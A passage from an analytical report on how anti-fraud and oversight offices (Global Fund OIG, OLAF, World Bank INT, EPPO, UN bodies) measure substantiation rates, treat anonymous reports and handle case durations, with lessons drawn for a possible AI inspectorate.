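According to the Global Fund's *2025 OIG Annual Report* (2026), implementers' own oversight staff led the investigations in eight of the 14 substantiated cases. The Inspector General's staff therefore led the other six.

The office closed the eight cases with short briefing notes to management, because the wrongdoing had little effect on the programme or someone had already dealt with it. Some of the wrongdoing was still serious. In one case, a senior official demanded sexual favours from young women in exchange for access to vocational training, and the organisation that had engaged the official ended the contract. In another, vendors colluded over a $3 million contract while staff falsified the evaluation records. The implementer cancelled the award when it received the allegation, so the programme lost nothing.

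The published 52% includes both partly and fully substantiated cases. If investigators look into five allegations against a supplier and confirm one, the case can still count toward that figure. The share of fully substantiated cases may therefore be well below 52%.

The main text gives 27 closures, but the office's performance table lists 23 among cases open at the end of 2024 and six among new ones, for a total of 29. With 29 closures, the substantiation rate would be 48% (14 of 29, calculated). The difference hardly matters for judging the office, but a couple of cases can easily move a rate based on so few.

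The rough end-to-end yield for 2025 is 3.4% (14 of 416, calculated), or 1.4% counting only the six cases the office led itself (6 of 416, calculated). Neither figure describes what became of the 416 reports. The office's table shows that at most six of the closed cases were opened in 2025, so at least eight of the 14 successes came from cases opened earlier.

### What would count as success at OLAF and the World Bank?

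OLAF's closest equivalent to a substantiated case is an investigation that ends with at least one recommendation. Its headline figures don't include the share of investigations that end this way. OLAF (2026) listed 209 investigations closed "with recommendations issued" when it announced its 2025 results, which could mean that all 209 led to recommendations.

At least six of the 209 investigations ended without recommendations. OLAF concluded five investigations in Bulgaria in 2025 and recommended follow-up in two, according to the news agency BTA's *Bulgaria Brings No Charges on EU Anti-Fraud Office Recommendations Since 2021* (2026). In Spain, five of eight ended with recommendations, the newspaper Ara reported. The overall share that led to recommendations is therefore at most 97% (203 of 209, calculated). For the two countries together it was 54% (7 of 13, calculated), but 13 investigations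 in two countries are too few to represent the rest.

All 20 of OLAF's complementary investigations that closed in 2024 led to recommendations (100%, calculated), according to the Supervisory Committee of OLAF (2025), a panel of outside experts that monitors the office's investigations. Complementary investigations run alongside the EPPO's criminal cases so that the EU can recover money without waiting for a trial. OLAF proposed recovering money in 18 of them, about €160 million in total, and made disciplinary and administrative recommendations in the other two.

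OLAF's results in those 20 cases don't show that its investigators had become better at their work. The prosecutors must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime before they open a case, so these cases had already passed a demanding test. Some had begun as ordinary OLAF investigations, and OLAF reclassified them after it had collected much of the evidence. It finished a few of those within days.

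It is easier to put an upper limit on OLAF's end-to-end yield, the share of reports that lead to recommendations, than to calculate it. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the 12,959 reports OLAF received from 2022 to 2024 led to 564 investigations, of which OLAF had completed 197 and discontinued 11, with 356 still going on. Even if all 564 eventually produced recommendations, the yield would be 4.4% (564 of 12,959, calculated). The completed investigations can account for at most 1.5% (197 of 12,959, calculated). OLAF also transferred 162 matters to the EPPO at intake, and any convictions that follow won't appear in OLAF's own results.

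The World Bank's INT completed 54 external investigations in fiscal 2025 and submitted 19 cases to the Bank's suspension office. The ratio is 35% (calculated), but it isn't a substantiation rate. For example, INT may confirm misconduct without seeking a sanction, and some of the 19 cases may come from investigations that ended in the previous fiscal year. The 19 cases equal 0.4% (calculated) of the 4,268 reports received that year.

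The European Commission's *37th Annual Report on the protection of the European Union's financial interests* (2026) has two more sets of results for comparison. One covers the EPPO, which in 2025 issued 275 indictments, used simplified prosecution procedures in 99 cases and dismissed 292. The other covers cases that EU member states had reported as suspected fraud in farm spending and in regional and fisheries funds.

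| Body and period | Cases finished | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, 2025 | 27 | 14 substantiated, wholly or partly | 52% (published) |
| OLAF, complementary investigations, 2024 | 20 | 20 ended with recommendations | 100% (calculated) |
| World Bank (INT), fiscal 2025 | 54 | 19 cases sent for sanction | 35% (calculated) |
| EPPO, 2025 | 666 | 374 indictments or simplified prosecutions | 56% (calculated) |
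| Member states, farm spending, 2014 to 2025 | 1,319 | 804 with fraud established | 61% (published) |
| Member states, regional and fisheries funds, 2014 to 2025 | 1,207 | 579 with fraud established | 48% (published) |

Several of these shares are close to half, but that is probably a coincidence, because a partly confirmed allegation at the Global Fund is a very different outcome from an indictment by the EPPO.

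The substantiated share also depends on what an office counts as one case. In a scheme like the medical insurance fraud in the UN's Congo mission, an office that counted each suspect separately could record dozens of substantiated cases, while an office that counted the whole scheme as one case would record only one.

### How the standard of proof changes the rate

The standard of proof is how sure an investigator, official or court must be before treating an allegation as established. INT's standard, "more likely than not", requires them to be more than 50% sure. Criminal courts require far more certainty, because they can send people to prison.

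Suppose investigators finish ten cases and estimate the probability of guilt in each: 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The table shows how many they would substantiate under three standards of proof.

| Required certainty | Cases substantiated | Substantiation rate | Expected number of wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 7 | 70% (7 of 10) | 1.65 |
| At least 75% | 4 | 40% (4 of 10) | 0.5 |
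| At least 90% | 2 | 20% (2 of 10) | 0.15 |

The last column is the sum of each substantiated finding's chance of being wrong. Under the lowest standard, the office substantiates seven cases and should expect to be wrong about one or two of them. Under the highest standard, it is almost never wrong about the cases it substantiates, but it fails to substantiate several others in which the accused probably did it.

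A lower standard of proof is easier to defend when the consequences are mild or reversible. A body that can only recommend an audit can accept more doubt than one that can end someone's career. If an AI inspectorate's findings could lead a government to shut down a data centre, it would need a high standard of proof for that step, which would lower its substantiation rate.

Success rates can still be high under a strict standard of proof. In the EPPO's cases, courts applying the criminal standard issued 168 final decisions in 2025, and 159 were convictions, or 95% (calculated). Prosecutors generally take cases to court only when they expect to win, and the EPPO dismissed 292 cases that year without a trial. To interpret any success rate, a reader needs to know how much proof the decision required and how many weak cases had already been removed.

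### How a stricter intake raises the rate

Suppose an office receives 400 reports. Twenty have strong evidence, and investigators would confirm 80% of them. Another 40 have middling evidence, and investigators would confirm half. The remaining 340 have weak evidence, and investigators would confirm 5%. The office can choose how many to investigate.

| Reports investigated | Investigations | Substantiated | Substantiation rate | End-to-end yield |
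|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 20 | 16 | 80% (16 of 20) | 4% (16 of 400) |
| Strong and middling | 60 | 36 | 60% (36 of 60) | 9% (36 of 400) |
| All | 400 | 53 | 13% (53 of 400) | 13% (53 of 400) |

The office with the highest substantiation rate confirms the fewest cases, but it shouldn't necessarily investigate every report. Moving from the first row to the second adds 40 investigations and confirms 20 more cases, or two investigations per extra confirmed case. Moving from the second row to the third takes 20 investigations per extra confirmed case, which few offices could sustain. To decide where to stop, an office needs to know how often the next group of reports would hold up, which it can't tell from the average for the cases it already investigates.

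In 2018 the US Defense Department's inspector general published figures, reported by the Marine Corps Times, on complaints against admirals, generals and senior civilians. The office had been investigating a much smaller share of complaints than before and substantiating a much larger share of those it investigated. It credited "a more thorough complaint intake process".

| Year | Complaints | Share investigated | Share of investigations substantiated | Substantiated | Yield (calculated) |
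|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 395 | 74% | 14% | About 41 (calculated) | 10% |
| 2012 | 815 | | | 85 | 10% |
| 2015 | 711 | 34% | 26% | 64 | 9% |
| 2018 | 785 | 19% | 32% | 48 | 6% |

The newspaper's account has no investigation rates for 2012, but it gives the number of substantiated complaints, so the yield can be used to check the office's explanation. If better intake had removed only hopeless complaints, the substantiation rate would have risen and the yield would have stayed at about 10%. Instead, the yield fell to 6%. At the 2012 yield, the 785 complaints of 2018 would have produced about 82 substantiated cases, 34 more than they did.

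The yield held steady while the number of complaints doubled between 2008 and 2012, and it fell later, when numbers were fairly flat, so a flood of weaker complaints doesn't fit the timing. Senior officials may have behaved better in 2018. The new intake process may also have set aside some complaints that an investigation would have confirmed. Outsiders couldn't tell these possibilities apart because the report didn't explain how the office decided which complaints deserved a full investigation.

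### Should an office aim for 70%?

The Global Fund's Inspector General aims to substantiate 70% of its investigation cases in 2026. It had the same target in 2025, but substantiated only 14 of the 27 cases it closed, five fewer than the 19 it needed. It says that closing long-outstanding cases from before it improved its intake affected the result.

That is plausible, but cases with clear evidence may also finish sooner, leaving the doubtful ones open longer whatever the quality of intake. The member states' fraud cases fit this pattern. Of the farm-spending cases reported from 2021 to 2025 that are already finished, authorities established fraud in 73% (289 of 396, published). Subtracting these from the totals for 2014 to 2025 gives 56% for the older cases (515 of 923, calculated). In regional and fisheries funds, the share was 68% for the newer cases (195 of 288, published) and 42% for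 the older ones (384 of 919, calculated).

Only about a fifth of the newer cases had finished, so their figures mostly reflect the quick ones. National authorities may also have become better at spotting fraud, and these data can't separate the two effects. But if slow cases are weaker, the Global Fund's rate could rise for a year or two after it clears its old cases, then fall again as today's difficult cases close.

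Bad luck is a less likely explanation for the shortfall. If every case had a 70% chance of being substantiated, independently of the others, an office closing 27 cases a year would substantiate 14 or fewer in only about 4% of years. But nobody should treat a narrow miss as a failure, because the same office would substantiate fewer than 19 in about 42% of years while performing exactly as planned.

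Offices have good reasons to set some target. An investigation uses scarce staff time and is long and unpleasant for the people under suspicion. An office that confirms only one case in ten is probably opening too many, and a target gives its managers a reason to check whether a new case has enough evidence before they assign anyone.

The main danger of a target is that it rewards choosing easy cases. In the example with 400 reports, the office could reach 70% by investigating all 20 strong reports and only 10 of the 40 middling ones, substantiating 21 of the 30. It would ignore the other 30 middling reports, half of which would have held up.

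An office that chooses cases to raise its substantiation rate might ignore the most important reports. Suppose it can investigate either a $5,000 travel claim with forged receipts, which it has a 90% chance of proving, or suspected collusion over a $3 million contract, which it has a 40% chance of proving. A manager who cares only about the rate should choose the travel claim. But the expected amount of confirmed fraud is $4,500 for the travel claim and $1.2 million for the contract.

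An AI inspectorate would face a worse version of the same problem. A missed filing deadline would be easy to prove, but a much more important allegation, that a developer had hidden a dangerous training run, could be very hard to prove because most of the evidence would be on the developer's own computers.

The Global Fund has other targets that limit some of this behaviour. An office could protect its substantiation rate by never closing weak cases, because open cases don't count. But the Global Fund also expects its investigators to close half of the cases left open from the previous year, and in 2025 they closed 58% (23 of 40, published). Their attention to old cases may be why they missed the 70% target, which suggests they weren't managing their work around the substantiation rate.

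Another target requires every substantiated case that the office leads to identify money to recover or significant lessons, which discourages trivial findings. Neither target stops an office from turning down difficult reports before they become cases. To guard against that, an office would need to track its yield alongside its substantiation rate and have someone recheck a sample of the reports it turned down.

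### Do findings survive later decisions?

A substantiation rate reflects the investigators' own judgement of their work. Some findings then go to officials, prosecutors or courts, who can disagree. For example, the World Bank's suspension office returned cases to INT for lack of evidence after INT had thought them ready for sanction. A count of submissions would have included those cases as successes.

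In 2025 OLAF sent the EPPO 93 reports of possible crimes, and 59% of them (about 55) led to an EPPO investigation, according to OLAF (2026). Of the 172 crime reports that the European Court of Auditors counted for 2022 to 2024, OLAF sent 143 (83%, calculated) after its first assessment, without opening its own investigation. If the pattern was similar in 2025, the 59% mainly shows how often prosecutors agreed that a suspicion was worth pursuing, rather than how often OLAF's findings held up.

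The outcomes of OLAF's judicial recommendations to national authorities are a closer test of completed investigations. Of the 145 recommendations it issued from 2021 to 2025, 73 have led to decisions so far, and 37% of those were indictments (27 of 73, published). The other 72 are undecided, so the final share indicted will be between 19% (27 of 145) and 68% (99 of 145, both calculated).

The outcome also seems to depend on the country. OLAF's published indictment rate is 70% for Poland, 29% for Romania and 0% for Bulgaria, where authorities discontinued all five cases they decided. The counts are small, but national laws, prosecutors' priorities and the kinds of cases in each country probably explain much of the gap, since the quality of OLAF's work is unlikely to vary that much. A prosecutor may also drop a case because nobody can prove intent, even when a company clearly owes the money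 back.

Financial findings can be tested better, because when OLAF recommends recovering funds, the authority responsible for them decides how much is actually owed. The table uses European Commission percentages for recommendations with completed follow-up from 2016 to 2025.

| Type of money | Recommendations | OLAF recommended recovering | Authorities established as owed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
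| Revenue, such as customs duties | 600 | €4,178.5 million | €4,704.1 million | 113% |
| Spending managed by EU bodies | 206 | €78.0 million | €64.3 million | 82% |
| Spending managed jointly with member states | 242 | €941.1 million | €743.8 million | 79% |
| Spending managed by non-EU countries, international organisations and others | 121 | €110.6 million | €46.8 million | 42% |

For the three kinds of spending together, authorities established 76% of the amount OLAF had recommended (€854.9 million of €1,129.7 million, published). That is good for findings OLAF has no power to enforce, and much better than one would expect from the 37% indictment rate. The revenue figure can exceed 100% because authorities sometimes audit more widely and find more unpaid duties than OLAF did.

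The 42% in the last row may partly reflect cases where officials accepted that OLAF was right but decided not to claim the full amount. OLAF says authorities sometimes weigh a project's success against recovering the money, particularly in poorer countries where few organisations could take over the work.

These percentages are shares of money, so a few very large cases can dominate them. They also leave out 639 recommendations that OLAF is still monitoring. If disputed claims take longest to settle, the final shares could be lower.

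All of these later decisions test cases that an office took forward. Decisions to close a case or never open one get much less scrutiny. Nobody can go to the EU courts to challenge OLAF's decision to open or close an investigation, according to OLAF's Supervisory Committee, although people can complain to a separate official about breaches of their procedural rights. The committee sometimes examines cases that OLAF dismissed. For an opinion adopted in January 2025, it reviewed 20 harassment cases that OLAF had dismissed between 2018 and 2023 and nine harassment investigations that OLAF had completed. The review was meant to assess whether OLAF was the right body for such cases, so it doesn't provide an error rate for dismissals.

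## How many reports are anonymous, and do they hold up less often?

International investigators publish very little about anonymous reports, so the best figures come from companies. In the largest dataset, NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), 55% of the reports that the median organisation received in 2025 were anonymous. The median substantiation rate was 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones, so anonymous reports seem to hold up less often. Much of that gap may come from what people report anonymously and the channels they use, rather than from anonymity itself.

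### What the international offices publish

OLAF sorts incoming information only into public and private sources. Its statistical annex for 2025 has no category for anonymous reports, so signed and unsigned messages from private people are counted together.

OLAF's 2011 report uses the same two categories. That year OLAF received 1,046 pieces of information, 771 of them from private sources (74%, calculated). Public authorities rarely write anonymously, so the anonymous share was probably no higher than 74%. Private parties sent 66% of the reports that the European Public Prosecutor's Office received in 2025, so its anonymous share was probably no higher than that. Neither ceiling helps a planner much, since the true share could be 5% or 60%.

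The Global Fund Inspector General's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) promises confidentiality to people who make reports but doesn't show how many stayed anonymous. The World Bank and OIOS also combine anonymous and named reports in their totals.

UNOPS, a UN agency that manages projects and procurement, comes closest to publishing the share of its reports that are anonymous. In 2024 its investigators received 370 complaints and opened 167 cases, according to UNOPS's *Annual report of the Internal Audit and Investigations Group* (2025). Six of the cases (3.6%, calculated) came from anonymous complainants. Managers and staff referred 138, and outside parties such as vendors and insurance providers sent 15.

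The 3.6% is a share of cases opened, not of all complaints received. UNOPS doesn't give the sources of the other 203 complaints, which its investigators judged to be outside their mandate. Anonymous complaints could have made up anywhere from 1.6% of the total (6 of 370), if none of those 203 were anonymous, to 56% (209 of 370), if all of them were (both calculated).

The upper end is hard to believe, so anonymous reports are probably much rarer at UNOPS than at most companies. If 55% of UNOPS's complaints had been anonymous, as at NAVEX's median organisation, about 204 would have been anonymous and 166 named. Excluding four cases that grew out of other investigations, UNOPS would then have opened a case for 95% of the named complaints (157 of 166) and 3% of the anonymous ones (6 of 204). Few offices would treat the two groups so differently.

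The 138 cases that managers and staff referred may still include some anonymous tips. If a manager receives an unsigned letter and forwards it, the investigators may well record the manager as the source.

Two other UN bodies invite anonymous reports but don't give a separate count of them. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) uses an outside provider to run a web form and telephone lines that accept anonymous complaints (*Annual report of the Office of Audit and Investigations*, 2025). It took in 434 cases in total in 2024. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) relaunched its helpline in the year to June 2025 and lets callers stay anonymous (*Report on activities of the Inspector General's Office*, 2025). It recorded 2,011 complaints in total that year.

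An AI inspectorate could avoid this gap by adding one field to each record, showing whether staff knew who the author was when the report arrived. It could then publish an opening rate and a substantiation rate for named and anonymous reports. Staff should fill in the field on arrival and not change it later, because some people give their names once they trust the investigator. Moving those reports into the named group would probably remove some of the best anonymous reports and make the rest look worse.

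### What company hotlines show

NAVEX sells hotlines and case-management software, and its figures come from its own customers. They cover 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations, which together employ about 77 million people. NAVEX left out organisations with fewer than ten reports. North America accounted for 82% of the reports. NAVEX has a commercial reason to present anonymous reporting as useful, so its interpretations deserve more caution than its counts.

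The 55% is the median of the anonymous shares NAVEX calculated for each organisation, so a firm with 20 reports counts as much as one with 20,000. NAVEX also publishes the anonymous share of all reports on each of 24 subjects. Weighting those shares by the number of reports on each subject gives an overall share of about 28% (calculated). The two figures differ partly because large organisations, which probably account for most of the reports, tend to have lower anonymous shares.

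The share of reports that are anonymous also varies widely between organisations. It was below 12% in a tenth of them and above 84% in another tenth. Some of this variation probably comes from which channels each organisation counts. In the table, the first column pools all reports, and the other two give the value at the median organisation.

| Channel, 2025 | Share of all reports | Anonymous | Substantiated |
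|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 34% | 71% | 39% |
| Telephone hotline | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| Other | 41% | 3% | 60% |

The "other" channels include conversations with managers, emails, letters and visits to the compliance office. A company that logs only its web form and hotline will show a higher share of anonymous reports than one that also logs every conversation with a manager, even if employees at both are equally afraid to give their names.

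Most people would contact an AI inspectorate in writing and from a distance, so the 71% anonymity rate for web forms may be a better guide to its reports from laboratory staff than the 55%. Reports from the public may be anonymous less often, since NAVEX finds that outsiders such as suppliers and customers withhold their names less often than employees do. But UNOPS's experience suggests that the share of anonymous reports at an international office could be far lower than any of these figures.

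Other hotline providers report similar numbers. Safecall (2026) puts the anonymous share at 56% of its cases, after a 9% increase since 2019. Gregory Keating, of the law firm Littler, expects anonymous reporting to keep increasing because of job insecurity and fear of retaliation. He cites the compliance company Ethico, which found a 5% drop in the number of people who identified themselves. But NAVEX's dataset, the largest, doesn't show a clear rise. Its median anonymous share was 56% in 2022 and 2023, 54% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

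### How large is the gap?

At the median rates, an anonymous report is about two-thirds as likely to hold up as a named one (34% against 50%). The gap was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025, with the rate for named reports between 47% and 50% and the rate for anonymous reports at 33% or 34%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 52% that the Global Fund's Inspector General reported for 2025. That figure covers only cases that passed a strict intake screening, while NAVEX's customers count all the allegations they closed as substantiated, wholly or partly, or as unsubstantiated.

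That leaves out reports that an organisation closed for insufficient information. Leaving them out probably makes anonymous reports look more reliable than they are, because an investigator who lacks a fact can't phone an unknown author to ask for it. Suppose a company closes 100 anonymous reports, 20 of them for insufficient information, and substantiates 27 of the other 80. Its published rate would be 34% (27 of 80), although it substantiated only 27% of all the anonymous reports. If the company closed fewer named reports this way, the real gap between named and anonymous reports would be wider than the published one.

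Small numbers may also distort the medians. An organisation that closed three anonymous reports can only have a rate of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and one that closed two named reports can only have a rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. With many small customers in the data, the medians may fall on simple fractions such as a third and a half, so the gap of 16 percentage points is less exact than it looks.

Even a precisely measured gap in substantiation rates wouldn't prove that anonymous reporters are less truthful. Suppose 60% of the reports in each group are true, but investigators can prove 83% of the true named reports and only 57% of the true anonymous ones. The substantiation rates would be about 50% and 34%, with the whole gap coming from what investigators could prove.

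### Different subjects and different channels

People are more willing to give their names when reporting on some subjects than on others, and NAVEX's figures for 2025 show large differences. Each percentage here pools all customers' reports on that subject.

| Subject | Anonymous | Substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
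| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Bribery and corruption | 41% | 40% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

An employee who reports that a patient list was emailed to the wrong address usually has little to fear, and the email is proof. Accusing a manager of never promoting women is riskier for the employee and harder to prove, because the case depends on the manager's reasons. Anonymous reports would therefore include more claims that are hard to prove, and would hold up less often even if withholding a name made no difference.

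Suppose a company receives two kinds of reports. Reports of stolen equipment hold up 70% of the time and reports of unfair treatment 30% of the time, whether or not the sender gives a name. Half of the named reports are about theft, but only a tenth of the anonymous ones are.

| | Theft: reports | Theft: substantiated | Unfair treatment: reports | Unfair treatment: substantiated | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
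| Named | 50 | 35 | 50 | 15 | 50% (50 of 100) |
| Anonymous | 10 | 7 | 90 | 27 | 34% (34 of 100) |

The overall rates match NAVEX's medians exactly, even though named and anonymous reports hold up equally often within each subject. If the company's investigators saw only the last column and gave anonymous theft reports less attention, they would be neglecting reports as reliable as the named ones.

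The real mix of subjects is much less lopsided. If named and anonymous reports on the same subject held up equally often, about 49% of anonymous reports and 54% of named ones would hold up overall (calculated from NAVEX's figures for all 24 subjects). The mix of subjects would then explain a gap of about five points.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. More than half of the reports fall under broad headings such as "other human resources", which may contain very different complaints. If people report the least provable of those anonymously, the mix of complaints has a larger effect than five points. But some subjects may have low rates because so many of their reports are anonymous, and the calculation would then attribute an effect of anonymity to the subject.

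Differences in reporting channel could explain more of the gap. If anonymous and named reports made through the same channel were equally likely to hold up, the channel figures would imply rates of about 38% for anonymous reports and 51% for named ones (calculated), a gap of 13 points. This estimate is rougher because it combines shares of all reports with medians for organisations. It also overlaps with the estimate for subjects, so the two can't be added.

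The channel effect comes mostly from the "other" category, where 97% of reports are named at the median organisation and 60% hold up. Those reports may hold up often because investigators know whom to ask. It may also be because managers ask a few questions and drop the weakest complaints before logging any.

The other two channels, web and hotline, are more informative because both receive many anonymous reports. Web reports are anonymous more often than hotline calls, yet 39% of them hold up, compared with 33% of calls. This suggests that anonymity isn't the main reason reports fail. People who write may have time to look up dates and names that a caller would have to remember. It would be better to compare named and anonymous reports within each channel, but NAVEX doesn't publish those rates.

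### Why a missing name might matter in itself

Some anonymous reporters leave out facts on purpose, because the details that allow an investigator to check an allegation can also identify its author. If only six people at a laboratory knew about a hidden training run, a report that gives the run's date, its size and the computers involved narrows the possible authors to those six. If only one of them objected to the run at a meeting, leaving the report unsigned won't do much to hide who wrote it. A vaguer report can protect its author, but it gives inspectors less to check.

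An AI inspectorate would probably face this problem more often than the Global Fund does, because frontier training runs involve small groups with privileged access. Besides promising not to ask for a name, investigators would have to question the laboratory without repeating details that only a few people knew.

Anonymous reports are also harder to clarify, although many reporting systems let an anonymous reporter return to a report, add information and communicate with the investigator. At NAVEX's median organisation, reporters returned at least once to 31% of anonymous reports in 2025, up from 26% in 2024 but below the peak of 36% in 2019. An investigator who posted a question on any of the other 69% would have received no answer.

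It is unclear whether these conversations make reports more likely to be substantiated. NAVEX noted a slight rise in the substantiation rate for anonymous reports alongside the rise in follow-up, but the rounded rate hardly moved. Follow-up could still help without changing the overall rate much. Even if reports whose authors returned were substantiated 20 percentage points more often than the rest, a five-point rise in the follow-up rate would raise the overall rate by only one point (5% of 20 points).

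Comparing reporters who came back with those who didn't wouldn't show whether coming back helps a report hold up either, because people with strong evidence may be more likely to return. An organisation could test this more fairly by reminding a random half of its anonymous reporters to come back, then comparing how often each half's reports held up. The organisations in NAVEX's data have plenty of room to try this, since a tenth of them had a follow-up rate below 9% and another tenth had one above 53%.

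For some allegations, talking to an anonymous witness isn't enough. Most of the sexual misconduct cases that UNDP closed at the assessment stage in 2024 ended because of problems with victims' consent. At UNHCR, 47 sexual harassment complaints in the year to June 2025 implicated its own personnel, and in 29 of them the victim decided not to pursue a formal process. A colleague can report harassment anonymously and accurately even if the victim doesn't agree to take part.

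Retaliation is another example. An investigator can hardly establish that a manager punished an employee for speaking up without knowing who the employee is. That may be why only 31% of the retaliation reports in NAVEX's data were anonymous. Yet just 16% held up, the lowest rate of any subject, so a manager's motive is hard to prove even when the investigator has a name.

Malice is probably the explanation that worries accused people most. Someone who wants to harm a rival may prefer to stay anonymous because they are less likely to be punished for lying. But a substantiation rate doesn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes or true allegations that couldn't be proved.

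UNHCR's results suggest that few of the allegations it investigates are plainly false. Of the 188 investigations it finished in the year to June 2025, it substantiated 99, could not substantiate 45, closed 35 early and found nine (5%, calculated) to be unfounded. Some of the nine may have been honest mistakes. UNHCR doesn't divide these results by anonymity. Its intake staff had also closed many other complaints before investigation, so malicious reports may be more common among all the complaints it receives.

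Investigators may also put less effort into anonymous reports because they expect them to fail. Fewer would then hold up, which would seem to confirm the expectation. NAVEX found that anonymous reports took slightly longer to close than named ones, which is some evidence against this, since reports that were quickly dismissed would probably close sooner. But closing times are a poor measure of effort, because a file can stay open for weeks while nobody works on it.

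Researchers could test more directly whether anonymity affects investigators' effort by giving two groups of investigators the same allegation, with a name on one version and none on the other, and comparing how much work each group proposes. An office could do something similar at intake by hiding the name field from the person who first scores the allegation.

UNHCR is moving its complaint registration and intake to an AI-led process. If an office trained such a system on past outcomes, the system could repeat the same mistake by scoring anonymous reports lower even where they had failed only because investigators had neglected them. The office could check for this by having people investigate a random sample of the low-scoring reports without seeing the scores.

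### What would an office lose by ignoring anonymous reports?

Even if anonymous reports are weaker, an office that ignored them could lose many confirmed cases. A company that closed 100 reports and matched NAVEX's medians would confirm about 19 of 55 anonymous reports and 22 or 23 of 45 named ones. Anonymous reports would make up about 45% of its confirmed cases. If only 28% of its reports were anonymous, which is the share across all of NAVEX's reports combined, they would still make up about a fifth of confirmed cases (all calculated).

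Some anonymous reporters would presumably give their names if they could not report anonymously. If their signed reports held up 50% of the time, like other named reports, about 37 of the 55, or roughly two-thirds, would have to sign for the company to confirm as many cases as before. If fewer signed, the substantiation rate would still rise, but the company would confirm fewer cases.

The loss would also be large for some serious subjects. In 2025, people withheld their names in 54% of human rights reports and 52% of reports about unfair competition, a category close to the bid-rigging that development banks investigate. Together these categories make up only about 0.2% of all reports in NAVEX's data, so an office that looks only at overall rates could easily overlook them.

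The share of bribery reports made anonymously rose from 24% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, but 40% of all bribery reports were substantiated in both years. If anonymous reports were 16 points less likely to hold up than named ones, the 17-point rise should have lowered the overall rate by about three points (calculated as 17% of 16 points).

That is weak evidence, because other changes, including changes in NAVEX's customers, could easily hide such a small fall. By contrast, the anonymous share of human rights reports rose from 42% to 54% over the same period, and their substantiation rate fell from 43% to 38%, a larger fall than the general gap implies.

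These figures don't show how many people would have stayed silent without an anonymous channel. Speaking up can be dangerous, at least where UNHCR works. In the year to June 2025, the agency closed 16 investigations because of security risks to victims or witnesses, and it decided not to open some others. Some people there might only dare to report anonymously. But anonymity would protect only the person reporting, and investigators might still have to stop if their questions put other witnesses in danger.

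## How long do cases take, and why do backlogs form?

Most of these offices take six months to two years to finish an investigation, and longer if they publish the result. The averages in the table come from the Global Fund, UNOPS (2025), the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) and the Supervisory Committee of OLAF.

| Office and period | What the office timed | Average | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
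| Global Fund, 2025 | Intake | 50 days | 60 days |
| UNOPS, 2024 | Completed cases | 5.8 months | |
| UN (OIOS), July 2024 to June 2025 | Completed investigations | 11.4 months | |
| OLAF, 2024 | Complementary investigations | 12 months | |
| OLAF, 2024 | Other investigations | 24 months | |
| Global Fund, 2025 | Cases closed without a published report | 14.8 months | 14 months |
| Global Fund, 2025 | Producing a report for publication | 33 months | 20 months |

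The Global Fund has kept all three targets for 2026. If it starts timing an investigation when intake ends, someone whose report led to an unpublished case in 2025 waited a little over 16 months for a result. The 33-month figure is based on only five reports, and the office says a few outliers pushed it up. Investigators had to widen the scope of some cases, and discussions with the Fund's management before publication took a long time.

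OLAF's complementary investigations took half as long as its others, partly because it reclassified some ordinary investigations as complementary when they were nearly done. But those that were complementary from the start averaged only 381 days.

Reporting a case to prosecutors takes much less time than deciding whether a crime occurred. The EU's auditors found that sending a crime report to the European Public Prosecutor's Office added 17 days on average, according to *European Court of Auditors*, a summary of the audit in the Romanian newspaper Bursa. Assessing whether a crime had occurred took more than 100 days in 19 cases, and 256 days in the slowest.

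Investigations this slow would be a problem for an AI inspectorate. If a laboratory employee reported a forbidden training run with three months left, even an investigation at UNOPS's pace would probably end after the model had been trained. The inspectorate would need some power to act before it reached a finding.

### Finished cases and open cases

On average, OIOS's completed investigations had taken 11.4 months, and its open ones were 7.5 months old. The second figure is lower because it leaves out the time the open cases will still take.

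If every case took exactly 11.4 months and new ones arrived evenly, the open cases would be 5.7 months old on average, half the full duration. The real figure is higher because durations vary, and long cases make up a larger share of open cases than of new ones. Suppose an office opens two cases every month, one that will take three months and one that will take 21. The average duration is 12 months. At any moment the office has three short cases and 21 long ones open, and the average open case is 9.4 months old, compared with six months if every case took 12.

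If *D* is the duration of a case, the average age of open cases is the mean of *D*² divided by twice the mean of *D*. Assuming a steady workload, the standard deviation of *D* calculated from OIOS's two figures is about 6.4 months, so some of its cases must take far longer than 11.4 months.

OIOS cut its average completion time by almost four months in a year, while the average age of its open cases stayed the same. The improvement is probably real, because if OIOS had achieved it by finishing easy cases and leaving hard ones open, the open cases should have grown older. But the improvement may not have reached the slowest cases yet, because if every kind of case had sped up by a quarter, the open cases should in time have become younger.

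An average for completed cases can also understate how long cases take when many are still open. UNOPS opened 24 sexual misconduct cases in 2024 and closed 13 of them by the end of the year, after an average of 60 days. That average excludes the other 11, ten of which had been open for three months or less. UNOPS does seem to be quick, but the average for all 24 will almost certainly be more than 60 days.

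Clearing old cases has the opposite effect. Suppose an office closes 20 cases a year, each after ten months. The next year it closes 20 more like them, plus five that had been open for 40 months. Its average completion time rises from ten months to 16, although it did more work and its remaining cases are younger. A manager judged only on that average would score better by leaving the five old cases open.

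For this reason, an office should also publish the age of its open cases. OLAF reports the share of its ongoing investigations that have lasted more than 20 months, which ranged from 21% to 38% between 2021 and 2025. The Global Fund's target of closing half of the previous year's open cases serves a similar purpose.

### Little's law

The number of open cases, the number arriving and the time each takes are linked by Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

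*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of open cases, *λ* (lambda) is the number of cases that arrive per year, and *W* is the average number of years a case stays open.

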